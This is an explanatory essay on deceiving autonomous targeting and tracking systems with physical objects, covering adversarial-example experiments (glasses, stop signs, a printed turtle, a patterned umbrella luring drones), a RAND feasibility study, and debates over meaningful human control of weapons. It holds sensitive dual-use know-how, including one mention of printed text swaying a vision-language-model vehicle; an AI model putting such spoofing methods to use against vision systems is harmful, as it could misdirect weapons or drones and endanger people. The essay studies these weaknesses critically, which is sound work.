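# Deceiving autonomous targeting systems, and what it means for human control of weapons

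## What is autonomous targeting, and what is human control supposed to do?

Autonomous targeting means using sensors and software to find a target, and in some weapons to attack it, without a person carrying out those steps. A weapon that both finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on is an autonomous weapon system. Under a similar definition that the United States has put to the United Nations, the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics find this definition too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It certainly covers the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that loiters over an area and attacks radar transmitters.

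The Harpy can recognise its targets fairly easily because a working radar gives off a signal that little else resembles. A weapon with a camera has to tell from a picture whether the shape beside a road is a missile launcher or a timber lorry. Nobody knows how to write rules for that, so engineers train software on large numbers of labelled pictures. This software makes mistakes, and an opponent can cause them by putting things in front of the camera. Human control is the usual proposed remedy, partly on the idea that a person will catch the machine's mistakes.

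### From image to strike

An engagement starts with a stream of camera images. In detection, software marks the patches of each image that probably contain something of interest. In recognition, it labels each patch (truck, tank, radar vehicle) and scores how well the patch fits the label. Tracking links the patches from one image to the next, so that the software can follow the same truck while the truck and the camera both move. Selection is the choice of which detected object to attack. A person or a machine then commits to the attack, and guidance steers the weapon to the target.

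Many systems run detection and recognition in a single pass, and some weapons don't need every step. If a person marks the target by hand, the software can track that patch of the image without recognizing what is in it.

In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered test range, picked out several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The flight reached the wider press only in September, when Amir (2026) reported it for TechRadar in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and noted that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechRadar story, adds that people also defined the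 mission, set the limits and pressed the button that started it. They kept a pilot in reserve on a live link throughout, but the pilot never had to step in. BAE Systems left the strike out of its press release about the event.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software in more detail, though it names a different aircraft and different target vehicles, so it may be describing another flight at the same site. The software reduces every detection to a label, a place in the image, a confidence score and a time. It uses these to estimate the object's position on the ground, and it ranks all current detections with a weighted formula. It sends the top-ranked detection to the navigation software as the target, and the drone pursues it without an operator taking part. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position while the software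 keeps searching, and once the software has a match above a set threshold, the drone steers toward it.

It is hard to identify a point in this chain where anything decides to attack, because whatever scores highest becomes the destination. Someone did judge that one kind of vehicle matters more than another, but they did so when they configured the ranking, without any particular vehicle in view. Scaleout describes no later step that checks a label by other means. If recognition mislabels a lorry, the ranking, navigation and steering can all work perfectly and still take the drone to it.

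### Where a person can act

People can control an autonomous weapon by approving each strike, by watching it with the power to stop a strike, or by setting limits beforehand and letting it act within them.

In a British test swarm, the drones picked the targets and a human approved the strikes. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), drawing on The Telegraph, describes eight quadcopters that took off by themselves in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets. Supervision with a veto is more common in weapons that defend a ship or a base against incoming fire, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. Their operators may have time to call off an interception but hardly enough to authorise every one.

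BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* argues for setting limits beforehand. The machine is permitted to act within a defined boundary, much as commanders trust a drone operator to fly the aircraft but keep decisions about the mission for themselves. The Netherlands has similarly argued that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, object that such control helps little when a weapon pursues targets of opportunity that nobody identified during planning, and that the problem is most troubling where civilians are present. The same objection can be made to the Swedish map, since drawing a boundary limits where a mistake can happen without determining what will be inside when the drone arrives.

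Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels of human control. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort. At the lowest, people set the goals at the start and the weapon then acts alone. They would make the top two levels the default and allow the third and fourth, if at all, only as exceptions that states have agreed on. Approval alone might be enough for a target that people had already identified and mapped, and a veto might be enough for defending an occupied site. They rule out the lowest level. They also treat learned decision-making as a reason to require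 more human control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

The Swedish trial had a pilot on standby and a live link, so it looks like supervision, one level above the bottom of this scale. Jamming can cut that link, and the same aircraft running the same software would then drop to the lowest level.

### Following a target and choosing one

Ukrainian and Russian drones now fly part of an attack by themselves, in large part because of jamming. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI gone wrong, describes a Ukrainian crew's attack on a building in Borysivka. Russian jammers had defeated earlier attempts. For the next one, the pilot used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot pointed the drone's camera at one side of the building, a colleague checked the image and then a digital map,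 and they agreed it was the target. The pilot then flicked a switch, and the drone flew down without further outside guidance.

People selected the target here by looking at the building and comparing it with independent information. After they committed to the attack, the software took over for the last stretch, which engineers call last-stage or terminal guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found this typical of AI in Ukraine's forces. AI helped with recognition, tracking and navigation, including over the last mile, but did not provide full autonomy. The study also found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a drone described as autonomous in a press report may only be unmanned.

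On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreck believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays The New York Times. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a campaign newsletter based on the same reporting, adds that the investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator, and that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. Even in this case, people sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software was meant to find the tanks once it arrived. As far as the reports show, the deaths came from a miss, not from the software misidentifying a target.

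A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a test in which ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and struck without a human taking part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine's current rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The claim therefore rests on the word of a manufacturer who wants those rules changed. The Zaporizhzhia case is supported by physical wreckage, though the analysis comes from a party to the war.

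A drone that follows a target chosen by a person may look the same as a weapon that chooses its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that its software carries out, depending on the mission. Deception affects the two arrangements differently. If a tracker is misled, the weapon leaves a target that a person has examined and approved and goes to something that nobody has, so even a sound approval no longer applies to where the weapon is heading. A misled weapon that selects its own targets may hit an object that no person has ever looked at.

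### Why machine vision fails on easy pictures

To train a recognition system, its makers show it a picture, compare its answer with the correct label, and adjust millions of internal numbers to make the answer slightly better. After they repeat this over a great many pictures, the software has some combination of image features that distinguishes the labelled categories in the training pictures. That combination may not be the one people use. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in front of trees, the software may treat trees as evidence of a tank. A person recognizes a tank on a beach without hesitation because they know what a tank is for and roughly how it is built, neither of which depends on the background.

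Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe targeting software as brittle, meaning that its performance falls, often quickly, when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a human would expect to make no difference. Their example is a system trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A weapon trained on landscapes from all over the world can also become brittle if its makers test and tune it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the software more closely to the test location, so it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody would find out until it was used there. Manufacturers do not dispute the general point. Scaleout writes that arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade a fixed model over time, and that heavy fog caused problems for its detection software in Sweden. It proposes to keep retraining the software on what units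 encounter in the field.

Those failures are accidental, but an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made to cause a learning system to get something wrong. Physical spoofing does this with a real object or pattern in view of the sensor, without access to the software. Researchers have tried it on drones that track by camera. Both accidental and deliberate failures may come from the same weakness. The software relies on features that a person would not rely on, and either fog or an opponent can disturb them.

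Deception makes trial results a less reliable guide to how a system will perform in battle. Suppose a system mislabels one vehicle in a hundred during trials. That figure is an average over the scenes the testers used. If errors are accidental and the battlefield roughly resembles the trials, a commander can expect about one error in a hundred and plan for it. But an opponent who has found a scene that produces the error can present it every time. The error rate in battle could then be anything up to 100 percent, even if the trial figure was accurate for the trials. If the drones in a batch carry the same software, they may well all make the same mistake, whereas accidental errors would be more scattered, at least where conditions vary.

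Amoroso and Tamburrini use this research to argue for human control. They write that adversarial testing has shown that learned systems are prone to counter-intuitive and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily detect and avoid. This is plainly right for many laboratory pictures, where anyone looking at the picture can see what the object is. But an operator with a few seconds, a small screen and a box already marked "launcher" may find the mistake much harder to detect. An opponent who expects a human check also has good reason to try to fool the human.

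### What the human is there for

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to the centre of the debate with a series of papers, beginning in 2013, that asked for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The phrase had appeared in writing on robotic warfare about a decade earlier, and in 2012 the US Department of Defense had called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Amoroso and Tamburrini think "meaningful human control" caught on partly because anyone can understand it and partly because it is vague enough for states that disagree to share. It also let diplomats avoid the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, on which they were making no progress. In 2018 the government experts who discuss these weapons in Geneva accepted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions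 on lethal force, and the drafts there now use the longer phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". There is still no agreement on what a person has to do to satisfy any of these wordings.

We can make the phrase more definite by asking what the control is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini find three purposes, each answering an objection to autonomous weapons.

The human is there as a fail-safe, to stop an attack before it breaks the law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Machines may fail to meet any of these requirements, especially when conditions change in ways nobody foresaw.

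Human control is also meant to keep someone responsible for an attack, so that there is at least a person to question about it. If a machine does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmer and the officer who approved the weapon for service can each say that they played only a small part and could not have predicted what the machine did. Criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and none of them may have had any of these.

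Another argument for human control appeals to human dignity. It holds that a decision to kill someone belongs to a moral agent, who can understand what a death is. On this view, handing the decision to a machine wrongs the victim, even if the target is lawful and the machine never makes an error.

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a farm trailer that the screen labels a rocket launcher. A human made the decision, and an inquiry can identify who it was. One could reply that a choice based on false information is hardly a choice, or that it is unfair to blame an officer who had no way of knowing. Both replies have some force. They show that dignity and responsibility may also depend on noticing errors, but only indirectly and with further argument. Preventing the strike depends directly on the officer seeing that the object is a trailer in time to say no.

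## What have experiments shown about misleading machine vision with physical objects?

The farm trailer labelled a rocket launcher was an imaginary case. Published experiments have used glasses, road signs, a toy turtle and consumer drones, but in the earliest ones researchers only edited picture files. They changed the colours by amounts too small for a person to notice, and recognition software then gave the wrong label. Somebody standing in front of a camera can't edit its files and can only put something in view. The distance, the angle, the light and the camera's own noise all alter the picture before it reaches the software, and in several early tests these changes were enough to make the effect disappear. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that such results gave some reason to think working systems were safe in practice.

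### Glasses, a stop sign and a turtle

In 2016 three researchers photographed themselves wearing glasses with specially printed frames and gave the pictures to software trained to recognise their faces, which mostly failed to do so. When they tried to pass for a specific other person, two attempts worked in every photograph, but two others worked in only about one in six. The researchers had trained the software themselves, and the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. They also misled a commercial face-recognition service, but only with edited image files, so they did not test whether real glasses would work on it.

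The glasses experiment had kept distance and lighting steady, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues moved outdoors for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They altered a stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, at various angles and distances of 5 to 40 feet. Their software labelled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every photograph. They then fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. The software made the same mistake in 84.8 percent of the video frames they sampled. It classified an unaltered stop sign correctly throughout.

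The phone only recorded the sign, and no driving system reacted to it. The researchers also cut the sign out of each image by hand before the software labelled it, so they tested recognition but not detection in the chain from image to strike. When they later cropped the images more or less at random, the software gave the intended wrong label less often, in about 70 percent of cases, but still misread the sign in some way in about 90 percent. They had built the software and knew everything about it, and they called it an open question whether the attack would work on unknown systems.

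Researchers soon disagreed over whether altered stop signs could also fool detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result in its title, using data that Eykholt's group had shared. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper and that they had since misled one with an improved version of their method. Still, the exchange showed that fooling software that labels a cropped image of a sign doesn't necessarily mean fooling software that has to find the sign first.

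Athalye's group 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A widely used image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. In the same test with a baseball, the classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. It reliably recognised unaltered prints of both objects. The researchers had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the mistakes didn't depend on any resemblance between the object and the wrong label, unlike accidental errors such as confusing one large vehicle with another in fog.

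The turtle experiment showed that a solid object can still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes, which people had doubted. The wrong answer, "rifle", makes the result easy to overinterpret. The classifier was a general-purpose program that anyone could download, and the researchers could inspect all of it. Its task was not to look for weapons or to find anything in a busy scene. Athalye and colleagues concluded that they had conclusively shown a practical concern for real-world systems, but they did not test one.

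### Trying it on whole cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Without inside knowledge of the software, the researchers made altered signs that consistently misled a car's sign reader in ordinary driving conditions. This went a good way towards answering the question that Eykholt's group had left open, at least for one product.

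Five years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, tested how far such results extend. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they used four recent car models from brands among the best-selling in the United States. One model read both stop signs and speed-limit signs and the other three read one kind each, giving five sign-reading functions. The team tested each function on six altered signs based on earlier published work, and drove every combination three times. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly on every run. The attacks had an average success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported for systems whose inner workings the attackers didn't know.

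The failures behind that average all came from one car's reading of stop signs. In both successful combinations, the car missed the sign on all three runs, yet it read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. No car in the test therefore had a 6.67 percent chance of failing; in each combination, the car failed on every run or on none. As with error rates from weapon trials, the average doesn't show what an opponent could do after finding out which model is vulnerable. The tests also took place in easy conditions, at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and three runs per combination can't rule out occasional failures in the other 28.

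Part of the explanation seems to lie outside the recognition software, in how the cars store signs. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. Eykholt's group had counted wrong frames, but a car with this kind of memory could misread most frames and still show the driver the right sign after a single correct reading on the approach.

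*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) draws the same lesson from another study, in which a detector missed its object more than 70 percent of the time, yet the complete driving system, with its tracking, planning and control, could carry on as before. It concludes that tests need real hardware whose actions affect what it senses next. Some newer machines decide what to do using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. *CHAI* (2025) found that printed text in view could reliably sway the decisions of a robotic vehicle of this kind.

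### An umbrella and three drones

Many consumer drones can follow a person by camera. The user picks someone on the screen, and the drone keeps that person centered in the picture and tries to stay at the same distance. People mostly use this to film themselves, but some American police departments and stalkers use it to follow others. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues, from the Irvine laboratory that ran the car tests, studied whether the person being followed could disrupt the tracking.

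Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to draw a drone closer to the person it was tracking. When the person opened the umbrella while standing still, the tracking software registered them as moving away, and the drone flew closer to restore the distance. The researchers presented the work in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading computer-security conference. Earlier experiments had usually tried to make tracking software lose its target, which an operator can often correct by selecting the target again. Selecting the target again does not help if the drone has already been caught in a net.

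The researchers bought three commercial drone models and flew each one ten times, without knowing their internal software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the person. In six flights it came within 9 metres, which the researchers took as the reach of a net gun, and in three of those it came within 6 metres. It never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are very light drones that follow from only about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight.

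The Mini 4 Pro had to come only 3 metres closer to pass the 9-metre mark and count as a success. A "crash" meant that the drone ended within half a metre of the person, whether or not it hit anything. An observer walking beside the flight path judged the drone's position against markers on the ground, and the researchers combined this with its recorded height to calculate the distance. This method seems accurate enough to tell 2 metres from half a metre, but less reliable for judging whether a drone that stopped at about 9 metres had passed the mark.

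The drones often approached the umbrella, but nobody steered one anywhere else. In four of its ten flights, the Mini 4 Pro stayed more than 9 metres away. These measurements show less control than two accounts of the work describe. Bell's *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, the university's announcement, quotes Xie on how easy it was to "seize control" of an autonomous drone. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, similarly writes of consistent, deliberate control over the flight path.

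There is decent evidence that the pattern caused the drone to approach. The researchers' recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella as the drone came forward. They also made several umbrellas, and only one worked on the commercial drones. In separate tests on recorded video, tracking programs mostly kept working when the person held an ordinary umbrella. So an umbrella alone, even one with an odd design, doesn't seem to be enough to mislead a tracker.

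But the 60 and 80 percent success rates are for the one umbrella that worked. Because the others failed, someone who knew nothing about the drone and had to pick an umbrella beforehand would have done worse on average, perhaps much worse.

Ten flights per model is also a small sample. If we treat the flights as independent, the Neo's six crashes in ten are compatible with a long-run crash rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent, and the Mini 4 Pro's ten flights without a crash are compatible with a rate of up to about 31 percent. The difference between the Neo's six crashes and the HoverAir's eight could easily be chance.

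The gap between those two and the Mini 4 Pro probably isn't chance, but it has more than one possible explanation. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on the state of its own tracking. According to DroneXL, the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so it can't check the camera's reading against anything else on board. The Mini 4 Pro also had to cover more than 11 metres to count as a crash, while the others had to cover about one and a half. Because the study didn't start all three from the same distance, it can't show whether the Mini 4 Pro did better because of its design or because it had farther to fly.

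In all of these FlyTrap flights, the drone followed the person its user had chosen but misjudged how far away that person was. It didn't switch to somebody else or mistake the person for another kind of object. The turtle and stop sign experiments, by contrast, produced wrong labels. The failure that matters most for a weapon is pursuing something nobody approved, and none of these experiments quite showed that. How far their results apply to military systems is a separate question.

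### Where the 100 percent comes from

FlyTrap reports a 100 percent success rate in pulling the drone close enough to catch it, interfere with its sensors or crash it. This figure comes from trials of four published tracking programs that the researchers could examine completely, running on a drone they had assembled themselves. The trials on commercial drones were separate and did not produce this figure.

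In these trials, an experimenter carried that drone towards the umbrella by hand, for safety and to make the distances easier to measure, and stopped when the tracking box was back to its original size. Xie and colleagues consider this a close approximation to what the drone would have done in the air. It may be a fair estimate of where the tracking software would have led the drone, but it leaves out the effects of flight. A flying drone tilts when it speeds up, gets pushed about by the wind and can overshoot, and any of these might make the software lose the person or might turn a near approach into a collision. The trials also used a location and a person that had appeared in the videos the researchers used to prepare the umbrellas.

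The starting distances make the 9-metre result look stronger than it is. The seven trials started at distances from 6 to 12 metres, and a trial succeeded if the drone finished no more than 9 metres away. If the starting distances were a metre apart, the drone began four of the trials already close enough to succeed as long as it didn't back away. One trial also began at the 6-metre threshold. Each percentage is based on very little data. The only 85.7 percent figure in this part of the results represents six trials out of seven.

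This objection doesn't apply to every 100 percent score. The researchers also counted how often the drone ended within half a metre, and no trial started anywhere near that close. Of the six set-ups they tested, two reached half a metre in all seven trials and four never did. Those two perfect scores are much stronger evidence than the 100 percent scores at 9 metres. They show that the approach could continue all the way to the umbrella, given full knowledge of the tracking program, a familiar place and a person carrying the aircraft.

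Full knowledge of the program made a large difference in the tests on recorded video. The researchers scored each frame against a range of stricter and looser standards and averaged the results. When they tested an umbrella on the program they had prepared it for, the average score was 53.6 percent with the same people and places, and 34 percent with both a new person and a new place. On a program they hadn't prepared it for, the average was 13.1 percent in one version of the test and 4 percent in another.

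An umbrella worked better on commercial drones than those last scores suggested, even though nobody outside the companies has seen the drones' software. It brought the Neo and the HoverAir to within half a metre in most of their flights. In the car tests, methods that had looked powerful in the original papers did almost nothing to most of the cars. This is probably because the machines handle errors differently. Most of the cars held on to a correct reading and ignored what came later, while a following drone acts on each new picture, and every movement changes the next one. A frame-by-frame score on a computer is therefore a poor guide to either machine, and can overstate or understate how well a method will work.

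### What the study leaves open

The flights covered a narrow set of conditions. FlyTrap concentrates on distances under 20 metres, the usual range at which consumer drones follow people, and the commercial flights all began at 12 metres or less. Bell writes that the method can work in a variety of weather and lighting, but the commercial success rates come from ten flights per model and aren't broken down by weather or lighting. The three commercial drones are small camera models for hobbyists, made by two manufacturers.

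Automatic checks that look for implausible behaviour in a tracker's output often missed the manipulation. Only 5.9 percent of 200 Americans surveyed online found the umbrella suspicious, but they were members of the public, and the survey did not test whether a drone operator watching a screen would notice something wrong.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main weakness is its heavy dependence on knowing the tracking software. They argue that this offers little reassurance, because people can buy a drone and reverse-engineer it. That is plausible for a drone sold in shops, but their experiments didn't test it, since they flew the commercial drones without such inside knowledge.

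Alfred Chen, one of the team's leaders, calls the finding a "double-edged sword" in Magill's *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (2026), because it could help a suspect escape a police drone or help a woman get rid of a drone that is stalking her. The $20 in the headline is the price of an umbrella and doesn't include the research that went into the one that worked and the others that didn't.

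The team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, but its article includes no reply. DroneXL also doubts that a simple patch would solve the problem, because the drones worked as designed with the images they had. All the flights took place before 22 December 2025, and manufacturers update the drones' software regularly, so the same ten flights might succeed more or less often today.

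## Does the laboratory evidence carry over to real weapons?

These experiments used hobby drones, family cars and programs that anyone can download. A weapon may well be harder to deceive. It may have radar or a heat-sensing camera in addition to an ordinary camera, it may be much farther from its target, and its makers keep the software secret. But people threatened by a weapon have far more reason to deceive it than the researchers did, and they may have months to work on the problem.

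### A sceptical study from RAND

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset in the near future. In their scenario, AI sifts camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, and people check whatever it finds. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset. The researchers tested parts of this scenario on computers and parts of it outdoors, with a real vehicle and a camera drone.

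*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from detection software pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply. The researchers' own attack reduced detection to almost nothing on stored images but was much less dependable outdoors, even though they had assumed an attacker who knew everything about the software. They couldn't reproduce some published attacks at all, and suspected that the papers had shown only their best examples. They also thought that an enemy with something to hide would often do better with cheaper, familiar methods that require no knowledge of AI.

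The study covers only attempts to make software overlook real targets, however. Zhang and colleagues left decoys and other false targets for future work because they had limited time and resources and because their sponsor preferred it. They therefore didn't study errors like labeling the imaginary farm trailer a rocket launcher. If software overlooks a real launcher, the attacker loses a target, but if it mistakes a trailer for one, people whom nobody meant to attack may die. RAND's conclusion also concerns surveillance from a distance, with analysts reviewing the results, so we can't assume that it holds for a weapon in the last seconds of its flight.

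One of RAND's reasons for reassurance is secrecy, which people often cite for weapons too. In a computer test on small pictures, the software labelled 73 percent correctly when nobody interfered. That fell to 8 percent when the attacker had an exact copy of the software, and to 18 percent when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training pictures, so secrecy made little difference. But the pictures were all much alike, and the attacker could change every pixel in them, which nobody can do to a real scene. Secrecy may help more outdoors, judging by how few of the cars misread altered signs. It doesn't last forever, though. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, Russians recovered a fairly intact Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that European allies had given to Ukraine, and took a particular interest in its seeker,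 the part that finds the target.

Another reason is that a weapon can compare data from several sensors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, finds that published work now extends to infrared as well as visible light, and to tracking over time. RAND's 2022 statement that adversarial attacks worked on only one kind of sensor at a time is therefore out of date. However, the review covers academic papers, and it calls for more realistic tests.

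Extra sensors also help only if the software combines them well. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, though nobody was trying to deceive it. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed the pedestrian's label at least six times, each time discarding its record of her movement. Two of the three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

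RAND also calculates that if an attack works on 99 percent of video frames, at 30 frames a second the AI would still recognise a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. The researchers say in a note that this assumes every frame is an independent attempt. But two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so software that fails on one will probably fail on the next. The correct frames could easily come close together, with a long gap before and after. In the car tests by Wang and colleagues, too, failures came all together or not at all.

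Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote that the risk "could change in the future", and later assessments are mixed. The National Academies' chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls attacks on AI components "of high consequence" and warns that testing cannot cover every possible attack. It expects strong cyber defence to stop many of these attacks, probably most, so it seems to be mainly about opponents who break into a computer rather than those who put something in front of a camera. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) is closer to RAND's view. It finds that academic work on adversarial AI often ignores operational conditions and may fail in real situations, and that someone who already has access to a system can often attack its AI more easily by ordinary hacking.

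These judgements all concern attacks that specialists design using knowledge of machine learning. Even if such attacks are impractical, an opponent may be able to mislead machine vision easily without them.

### Opponents with time and a motive

In *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems*, a 2020 essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that there is reason for concern. In civilian life, he says, we might hope that no one will try to deceive a machine, because doing so successfully takes a lot of effort. In war, the enemy has the time, energy and ability to make that effort. Armed forces also most want to send machines where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, and in those places the enemy has the most control over the surroundings, and so over what a sensor detects.

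Elie Alhajjar of the US Military Academy at West Point made this argument to a NATO audience two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Alhajjar takes much of it directly from Danks, so the two texts together provide little more evidence than one. Alhajjar adds that engineers did not design these learning techniques to compete with intelligent opponents. The military dangers in the chapter are hypothetical, such as a weapon mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Danks also gives no military case and argues from civilian experiments and the nature of war.

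Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes a military test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn a squad of soldiers when people approached. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to touch the sensor without being detected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a small fir tree.

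In a day, the Marines worked out that the system detected people who were walking, and found ways to avoid looking like that. They used no special pattern and made no calculations. This is the same weakness that makes forest-trained software fail in a desert, except that here the Marines caused the change on purpose.

The story is limited evidence. It rests on the recollection of one official, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Scharre. The system was a prototype with less than a week of training, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do even in 2023. Unlike an enemy, the Marines knew exactly what was in the training data, because they had supplied it. The system was meant to give a warning and had no weapon attached. As in RAND's study, the system failed to detect something, and nobody at the test tried to make it report a person who wasn't there.

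A company's own demonstration shows the opposite error. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented targeting software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, although nobody had set out to deceive it. The mistake is rather telling because companies usually choose their demonstrations with care.

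### The tyres on the bombers

In late August 2023, satellite pictures showed objects on top of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Sharper pictures soon showed that the objects were tyres. The War Zone, a military news site, counted at least eight aircraft with tyres on them: five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s. Later pictures showed other types of Russian aircraft covered in tyres.

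Russia's reason for using the tyres can only be inferred. The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare the scene below with a stored picture of the target. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune missile to hit targets on land, and a Ukrainian official told the site that the new version used this method. No tyres had appeared when simple Ukrainian drones attacked Engels-2 earlier. The timing fits this explanation well, but the missile's reported range was only about 250 miles, so it would have needed modifications to reach the base. The site acknowledged that the tyres might have another purpose and said it didn't know whether they worked.

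Others explained the tyres differently. In a CNN report that ABC17 News carried in September 2023, a NATO official said the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones, but added, "We don't know if this will have any effect." Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks aircraft and ships, suggested that they might stop fragments from an explosion overhead. The Russians could have had both aims.

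A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres at a public discussion in Washington. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation by the US military, but Moore's words were more general. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The remark doesn't show what the Russians intended, and Moore described no missile that had missed. Moore was a well-placed official, but Central Command is responsible for the Middle East, not Ukraine, and Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example".

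Moore was using the example to argue that the people who operate AI should be able to correct it quickly. If a new model takes six months, Moore said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. RAND had been more optimistic, estimating that engineers could develop a fix within days or weeks of noticing an attack and send it out within hours, so that a given deception would work only once. Neither estimate comes from a measured case. The difference matters because an enemy could use a six-month weakness for most of a campaign, whereas a weakness that lasts a week may not be worth the effort of finding.

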